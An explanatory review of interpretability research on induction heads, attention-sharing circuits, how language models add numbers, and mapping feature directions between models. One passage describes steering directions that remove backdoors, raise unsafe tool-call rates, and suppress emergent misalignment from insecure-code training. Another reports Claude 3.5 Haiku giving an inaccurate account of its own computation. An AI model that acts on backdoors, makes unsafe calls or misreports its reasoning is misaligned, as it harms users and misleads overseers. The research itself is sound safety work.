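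*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that is repeated once. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot be relying on familiar phrases.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. The paper measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a model that benefits from context has a negative score.

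Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, since ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Many measurements also changed smoothly from small models to large ones, and the researchers argued that a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation. They called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

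In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this argument on 12 models from three families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had discovered in 2023 and 2024. Averaging a function-vector head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, produces a representation of that task. Adding the averages from a few of these heads to the model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

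To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples were no longer informative. They replaced one head's output with its average ā over intact prompts for the same task. The head's score is the increase in the model's output f for the correct answer y:

score = f(shuffled prompt; head output = ā)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

They then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with average values and measured its accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. Accuracy fell more when they did this to function-vector heads than to induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

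Removing induction heads also seemed to hurt accuracy at first, but induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, so some heads with high induction scores also act somewhat like function-vector heads. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably.

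The original result could still be right. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads from models above 345 million parameters did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed with size. Researchers had used "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models, which were an ordinary model, one whose depth grew during training, and one that reuses its layers. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

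The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random sequences. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but probably does not remove it. Induction heads also remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed, while removing equally many other heads had little effect. Removing induction heads from a model with 3 billion parameters made its predictions much worse but still better than chance, so it may have had another way to do part of the task.

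The two kinds of head may also be related through training. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a step towards the more abstract mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) complicates this idea a little by reporting that models whose training discouraged copying still developed function-vector heads, though some induction heads may have remained.

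Heads that meet the definition of an induction head recur very reliably, and the scores used to identify them were similar across model sizes, but their importance for few-shot tasks varied. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing them hurt few-shot performance about as much as removing function-vector heads did. In the larger models, removing them had little effect on those tasks. Finding these heads in a large model is therefore not enough to show what they contribute.

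### Shared keys and values

All seven Pythia models in that study use standard attention, while many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values. Barez and colleagues see this sharing as an obstacle to circuit analysis. But *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), another single-author preprint, concludes that sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places and may make large deployed models easier to study than people expect.

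Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, in which six or seven query heads share each key-value head. The main measure was the number of ablations needed to do 80% of the possible damage to a task. On induction, this took 22 and 28 ablations in the two larger Pythia models, but only 2, 6 and 6 in the Qwen models. The difference between families was larger than the differences within them, even though the largest Qwen model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count.

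However, the ablations may not be comparable. Venkatesh explains that ablating one key-value head disables every query head that shares it. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The following table gives the number of ablations as a share of each model's key-value heads, assuming every ablation removed a different one. Each attention head in Pythia counts as one key-value head.

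| Model | Ablations needed | Key-value heads in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 384 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 1,024 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 48 | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 56 | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 112 | 5.4% |

The Qwen circuits are no more concentrated than the Pythia ones if each ablation removed a whole group of query heads that share a key-value head, but much more concentrated if each removed a single query head. The head rankings for indirect object identification suggest that whole groups were removed, since the five highest-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one key-value head.

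The number of heads found in Pythia may also depend on the measure. Xu found that six heads were enough to account for induction in Pythia 1B, using the same kind of random sequence. But Xu measured accuracy, which was only about 4% before any ablation. Accuracy that low can fall to zero while the model still gives the right token some extra probability, which Venkatesh's loss-based measure would detect. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues had found induction heads contributing to indirect object identification in that model. The model's failure may therefore have more to do with the artificial task than with a lack of induction heads.

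On indirect object identification, each Qwen model needed one ablation, and the Pythia models needed five, two and three. The difference is modest, and the Pythia counts are far below the "tens to hundreds" of heads that the preprint attributes to standard attention in general. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial heads are in layer 0, the first layer, whose output all later layers receive. Removing one of the two key-value heads there in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables half of that layer's attention, which could easily damage the model's processing in general.

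Two further results point in that direction. The same layer-0 head had the largest effect on both indirect object identification and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the tasks have little in common. And removing it made the model strongly prefer the wrong name, rather than just lose its preference for the right one. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer and found no damage, but this does not show how much damage removing other heads in layer 0 would do. In a small model that Xu trained, removing all 16 heads in the first layer raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.7 to 4.0, while removing four selected heads hardly changed it. This objection applies less to the induction result, because the heads with the highest induction scores in the two larger Qwen models are in later layers.

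The factual recall results have other problems. According to the preprint's text, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations and the larger Qwen models need one, which Venkatesh presents as a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the results table gives one ablation for all three models. If the table is right, the number of ablations does not change, though the most important head still moves from layer 4 to layer 0. The prompts also differed between families, with Pythia given sentences to complete and Qwen given questions to answer. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 ablations on facts it could recall and 93 on a smaller set that all the Pythia models could recall, so in some comparisons the choice of facts mattered more than the architecture.

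The study's main limitation is that it has only one model family for each kind of attention. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training procedures, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and any of these could affect their circuits. The results are a good reason to treat architecture as a separate variable, but they do not show that it matters more than size.

### A matched experiment

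*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a small model that computes its keys and values from a shared, compressed vector. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12, while earlier studies of standard attention had found such heads in several layers. The paper hypothesizes that the shared vector causes this clustering, but a single model cannot show whether the heads would have spread across layers without it.

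To isolate the effect of sharing keys and values, researchers would have to train pairs of models that are otherwise identical, using the same data in the same order, the same tokenizer, and the same amount of training. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters, so they would have to either add some elsewhere or accept a slightly smaller model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) applies part of this approach to induction by comparing models trained with equal amounts of computation.

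Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter model from six random starting points on stories that sometimes contained a code word to remember. All six models learned to retrieve it, but they used different heads. In one model, the circuit consisted of four heads in the first layer, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers made almost no difference. In the other five, the method identified heads in the last three layers. If starting values alone can move a circuit from one end of the network to the other, a difference between two models' circuits may have nothing to do with their attention design. Researchers would need more than one pair of models to compare the effect of architecture with the effects of size and chance. They would need several versions of each design, at several sizes.

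To compare a standard model with one whose query heads share keys and values, researchers would have to remove the same thing from both. Query heads that share keys and values still produce separate outputs, so researchers can ablate them one at a time, as in a standard model. A second test could remove whole groups of heads that share keys and values, and equally large sets of heads from the standard model. For each ablation, researchers should remove random heads from the same layer as a control, and measure the loss on unrelated text to detect general damage. They should also use identical prompts on which both models perform about equally well before any ablation.

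Venkatesh's conclusion would hold for the tasks tested if the models with shared keys and values lost the behaviour after researchers removed a smaller share of their query heads, and if this difference exceeded both the variation between starting points and the effect of size. If the difference appeared only when researchers removed whole groups, the size of the groups would explain it, and the circuits might be just as spread out as in Pythia.

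## Does the toy account of arithmetic hold in deployed models?

According to one hypothesis, a neural network adds numbers by turning them into angles and rotating. Researchers have studied addition in toy models, in open-weight models with billions of parameters, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we can follow this hypothesis from a toy network to a deployed model.

### Rotation in a toy network

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding these angles gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. So 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12.

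In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs. It learned to add the pairs it had not seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

By then, the network represented each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of turns the point makes as a goes from 0 to 113. To combine two numbers, the network used the identities

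cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. The cosines all peak together when c is the right answer. This network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Several circles help because one circle barely separates neighbouring answers. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores cos 0° = 1, while 2 and 4 score cos 30° = 0.87. If we add a second dial on which each hour is 150 degrees, 2 and 4 score cos 150° = −0.87 on it, so their totals fall to 0, while 3 has a total of 2. No wrong answer has a total above 1.

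The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values reduced the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports similar tests on new toy networks, in which five wave components of the MLP activations were sufficient and necessary for modular addition and subtraction.

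### The clock and the pizza

Even toy networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Both usually arranged the numbers in circles. The standard transformer used the clock algorithm, but a version with constant attention, which does not depend on the input, used what the researchers call the pizza algorithm.

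The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and doubling this gives 450, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint between 11 and 4, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling this also gives 90. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

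This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre itself. The difference is visible in the scores for a single circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. But the clock formula still explained 75%, which shows that an explanation can fit fairly well and still describe an algorithm the network doesn't use.

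The clock algorithm must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Networks switched sharply between the two as their width and attention strength varied. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm. Even in these toy networks, the circles were a more dependable finding than the method of addition.

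### Waves in language models

Ordinary addition does not wrap around. A circle with ten positions can represent the last digit of 15 + 93, which is 8, but a model also has to get the other digits right to output 108 instead of 98.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied how GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adds numbers. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. They then examined how each attention module and MLP changed the scores of all the possible answers, and described these changes as sums of waves. Slow waves raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder, for example all even numbers when the answer is even.

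To test whether the model used these waves, the researchers removed either the slow ones or the fast ones (those with periods of about 10 or less). The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention contributes more to the last digit. Removing the fast waves from both attention and the MLPs did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs also help with the last digit.

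The waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting values, it developed no such fast waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token.

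This is surprising, since the toy networks developed waves from sums alone. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers an explanation based on how numbers are split into tokens. If a model writes a long number as several tokens, it has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000. This is the same kind of task the toy networks learned, and it produces circular representations. If the whole number fits into one token, as in the GPT-2 experiments, other strategies also work, and the representation varies with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

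Zhou and colleagues also found waves in two models that they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2, after showing them four solved examples. For closed models, they had only the answers. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those of PaLM-2, were multiples of 10, and the researchers suggest that these models use waves too. But this pattern is weak evidence of the method, because a person who adds column by column and forgets a carry will also be wrong by 10 or 100.

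### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three pretrained models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the activation for a number a is approximately

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

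where C is a fitted matrix. The list has nine entries, a itself and two for each period. A point that goes round in a circle while also moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix formula by patching. It ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from patching in the real activation. The nine directions along which the activations vary most recovered 74% of that increase, and a polynomial recovered 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation, which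 is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

The helix was less complete on other tasks. It recovered 95% of the effect for subtraction, but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5, where the nine directions of greatest variation recovered 85%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

They also claim that all three models add with the clock algorithm, and they trace the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when the researchers held all but 1% of the neurons at their average values. When they replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves, GPT-J kept about 75% of that performance.

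The evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the clock algorithm requires. A helix for a + b describes how the model represents the answer, which it could have reached by using the pizza algorithm or looking up memorised sums. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

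### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that preserved 96% of the right answer's score, relative to the highest-scoring token, when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages.

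The end of this circuit depends mostly on about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers. These neurons respond to simple patterns. On the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron has a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

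They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic. The labels are approximate, because a neuron qualified if the overlap between its pattern and the ideal one exceeded 0.6. The interventions are better evidence. Setting all neurons of one type to zero lowered accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched a problem reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

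The heuristics also help to explain the model's mistakes. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues had expected too few neurons to respond to the problems it got wrong.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Both studies tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models cannot explain their different conclusions. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, but it can also be described as reading a wave with a period of 10. Describing a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 in this way requires waves with longer periods or the linear part of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as one ingredient of the heuristics, while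 Kantamneni and Tegmark describe individual neurons as sums of waves.

Researchers disagree about whether these parts form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think the models use a set of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use a clock, although they allow that it may be one method among several. A noisy clock could also give weak support to the right answer, so the pattern of mistakes does not show which account is correct. To find out, researchers would need to isolate the multiplication or find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different answers. Until then, heuristics are the safer description because they do not require the multiplication step, which nobody has found.

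### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers studied addition without assuming that the model uses waves. They built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph has two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The researchers compare the second path to a lookup table, like the single-digit sums that children memorise.

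The two paths are enough to find the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a 1 if its estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

The researchers tested the separation by changing features in Haiku. When they suppressed the rough features for the two inputs, the later features for the size of the sum weakened, but the path for the last digit did not change. Suppressing the feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the feature for a sum ending in 95 gave a wider range.

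Haiku also used the 6 + 9 feature in text that contains no written sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is more convincing than the suppression experiments because the intervention produced the last digit that the explanation implies, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do.

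The researchers also asked Haiku how it had found 95. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same rough-estimate and lookup features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

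The graph could still be missing a carrying step, because the learned features do not capture everything the model computes. The experiments therefore show that Haiku used these two paths, but do not rule out others. They also apply only when the model answers immediately, since a model that writes out the column sums first can carry the 1 in its text.

### Periods without a single algorithm

One path in Haiku handles the size of the answer and another handles the last digit, much like the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL. Since the researchers used different methods on different models, the agreement is unlikely to come from a shared assumption. The agreement is not exact, because some important features in Anthropic's graphs, such as one for sums that begin with 9, cannot be described as waves.

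*Convergent Evolution*, a later paper, reports waves in every language model it examined. But it also found that only models with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers represent numbers in groups that a linear classifier can separate. A researcher who finds waves in a new model therefore still has to test whether the model can use them to tell remainders apart.

The evidence that models use one general algorithm for arithmetic has not improved. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of errors in multiplication, describes research in which models had separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token. It also describes one explanation for mistakes in ten-digit sums, which is that noise in an internal carry signal makes a digit wrong by one. If that explanation is right, models may need some form of carrying for long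 numbers, even if Haiku could add 36 and 59 without it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, such as months of the year. Counting forward from one month to another is the toy task with a modulus of 12 instead of 113, so this is where one might most expect to find the toy algorithm.

Language models represent numbers with periodic features, as the toy network did, but the periods differ. The language models' periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit the decimal system, while the toy network's frequencies were unrelated to how people write numbers. The idea of a single, complete algorithm did not carry over. It had already failed for the toy network, where a small change replaced the "clock" algorithm with the "pizza" algorithm. These periods are a good first thing to look for when studying how a new model adds. But the toy network gives little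 reason to expect any particular method of combining them, and the interventions on Haiku suggest looking for several methods at once.

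## Can a finding about one model's representations be checked on another?

Anthropic's researchers tested their account of addition by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers who cannot read Haiku's activations can only look for the same features in another model. They then have to relate the two models' activations, which are lists of numbers with no shared labels.

### Why a direction cannot simply be copied

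In a hypothetical network with a two-dimensional residual stream, the direction (1, 0) stands for "French" and (0, 1) for "formal". We build a second network by rotating every activation a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x). The direction for "French" is now (0, 1), and the direction for "formal" is (−1, 0).

If we give the same turn to the weights that read the activations, the network's outputs stay the same. A later layer that computed w · h in the first network computes

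(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

in the second, where R is the quarter turn. The results are equal because turning two vectors together preserves their lengths and the angle between them. The networks compute the same function, but a direction copied from one means something else in the other. In the second network, (1, 0) is the opposite of "formal", so adding it makes the text less formal and no more French.

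The residual stream of a real transformer can be rotated in much the same way, because attention heads and MLPs read from it and write to it through weight matrices that can be adjusted to compensate. Two models with different random starting values therefore have little reason to use the same coordinates, even if they learn the same concepts. The neurons inside an MLP are more constrained because each passes through its own nonlinear function. We could reorder them without changing the result, but rotating them would generally change it.

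Separately trained models also differ by more than a rotation. They may have different numbers of dimensions, and one may represent concepts that the other lacks.

### Fitting a map between two models

Researchers can estimate the relation between two models from examples. They run both on the same texts and record an activation xᵢ from the first model and yᵢ from the second at each matching position. They then choose a matrix W and an offset b that minimise

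Σ ‖W xᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the second model's activations, and the second term discourages large entries in W. With λ = 0, enough text from the two toy networks would give W = R and b = 0. To move a direction v, researchers use Wv and drop the offset. A direction is a difference between two activations, so b cancels:

(W(x + v) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wv

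A linear map W from one model's activations to another's can have many free parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and the 70-billion-parameter version has 8,192, so W would have over 33 million entries. If the two models have equally wide activations, researchers can instead restrict W to rotations and reflections. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fits a map of this restricted kind on 3,000 emotionally neutral faces, without using the emotion vectors that it later transfers. If the faces showed strong emotions, the map could learn where the second model stores them, and a successful transfer would be weak evidence that the two spaces are alike in general.

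The map W can have a small prediction error and still map the direction v incorrectly, because W mostly fits the dimensions that vary most, and v may lie elsewhere. Researchers therefore add Wv to the second model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares the result with no steering and with an intervention fitted directly in the second model.

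Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between models of the same family, with a penalty that made each map roughly undo the other. They then started a computation in one model and finished it in the other. The combined model had a loss of 3.08 when going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07. The loss was 3.28 when going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, much worse than either model's own loss (2.52 and 2.36).

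The individual directions transferred unevenly. A probe trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors between two Gemma models. These vectors change the language of an answer, and after the move they worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. An average over languages would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular vector still worked.

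### When a mapped direction changes behaviour

In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps to transfer safety interventions between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Transferred steering vectors for removing a backdoor and for refusing harmful requests changed the second model's outputs in predictable ways. This is better evidence than a map that fits well, but the second model might also have responded to other vectors of the same size.

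In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) included several controls for this. They looked for a direction associated with unsafe tool calls, such as filtering job candidates by neighbourhood, in a smaller model and mapped it into a larger one of the same family. They fitted the map only on harmless tool use, after compressing each model's activations to 256 dimensions. The table shows how the rate of unsafe calls changed, in percentage points. "Native" directions come from the larger model itself.

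| Larger model | Mapped direction added | Native direction added | Mapped direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | not applied |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

The mapped direction beat the native one in Qwen, probably because the larger Qwen model made too few unsafe calls to estimate a native direction well. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.63 points, and performance on ordinary tool use hardly changed. These results suggest that the maps transferred meaningful information between the models.

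In another, less reassuring control, Bonás and colleagues built directions from the same kind of data with the safe and unsafe labels shuffled. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding such a direction raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the mapped direction did. The model may respond strongly to many of the differences among these prompts, which random directions would mostly miss. The size of the effect also depended on which language model judged the answers, ranging from 12 to 39 points for the subtraction in Llama.

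Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found a clearer failure to transfer between model families. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction found in the same model removed the code in 21 to 51 of 115 answers. Random and perpendicular directions of the same size did much less in three of the four models, and the difference was borderline in the fourth.

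Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve mapped directions had a substantial effect, each removing code from between 13 and 46 answers, but all six failed at least one control because a random or perpendicular direction did about as well. Several of these directions had looked good on geometric measures. For example, the one mapped from Gemma to Llama separated the misaligned activations from the normal ones with 87% accuracy.

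Syed suggests that the receiving models are sensitive to disturbance in general. The vectors' length may also have contributed. Random directions as long as Llama's own direction had almost no effect on it, so the mapped vectors may have been long enough that any vector of that length would suppress the code. Bonás and colleagues rescaled their mapped directions and chose a strength that preserved ordinary tool use. They also mapped directions only between models in the same family, so the studies do not really contradict each other.

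Adding a mapped direction cannot by itself show that a concept has the same causal role in both models, just as adding a direction in a single model cannot show that the model normally uses it. Subtracting the mapped direction in Llama-3.1-70B is better evidence, though the doubt about specificity remains.

### Features shared between models

Researchers can also match SAE features across models without fitting a map between them. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then used two scores to test whether the paired features had similar geometry. RSA correlates the distances between features in one model with the distances between their counterparts in the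 other. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of dimensions that correlate most strongly across the models.

Features from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. Their RSA score was only 0.195, compared with nearly zero for random pairs. A rotation preserves every distance, so RSA would be 1 if one set of features were a rotated copy of the other. The scores fit a looser relation, in which a linear map can align much of the two spaces but distances change.

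These scores also describe only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that were active mainly on punctuation and similar tokens, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. They could compare only models that split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons an outsider would want to make with a closed model.

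Models with different architectures can also share features. The Mamba architecture replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared SAE features in a Mamba model and a transformer, and reported that most were similar. They also found a counterpart of the induction circuit in Mamba, but it stored information about a token one position later. Similar features can therefore belong to somewhat different mechanisms.

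A base model and its post-trained version are easier to compare, since post-training starts from the base model's weights and the coordinates may barely change. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model usually also worked on the chat version, though an early Gemma model was an exception. In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found a problem with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. The usual training objective can make a feature seem unique to the chat model when the base model has it too, so lists of "new" features deserve some suspicion.

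Lan and colleagues found much less similarity between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only 7% of the pairs, and SVCCA was 0.3. But these models come from different releases, and their SAEs had different sizes and designs, so we cannot infer from this result how much post-training changed.

### The Jacobian lens

All these comparisons require activations from both models, so nobody outside Anthropic could use them to test a claim the company published about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that the model has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many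 brain systems can read.

They found these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final activation changes when a number at an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average this table over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

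They then apply the average to an activation h and convert the result into scores for tokens:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

where W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If we replaced J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, we would have the older logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

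Averaging over contexts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses it in one prompt. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in every context has an average effect of 0.4. If another direction raises the score by 0.8 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.8 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the Jacobian lens does not pick it up. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also concludes that averaging favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts and across distances in the text, but adds that this preference may be weak near the output.

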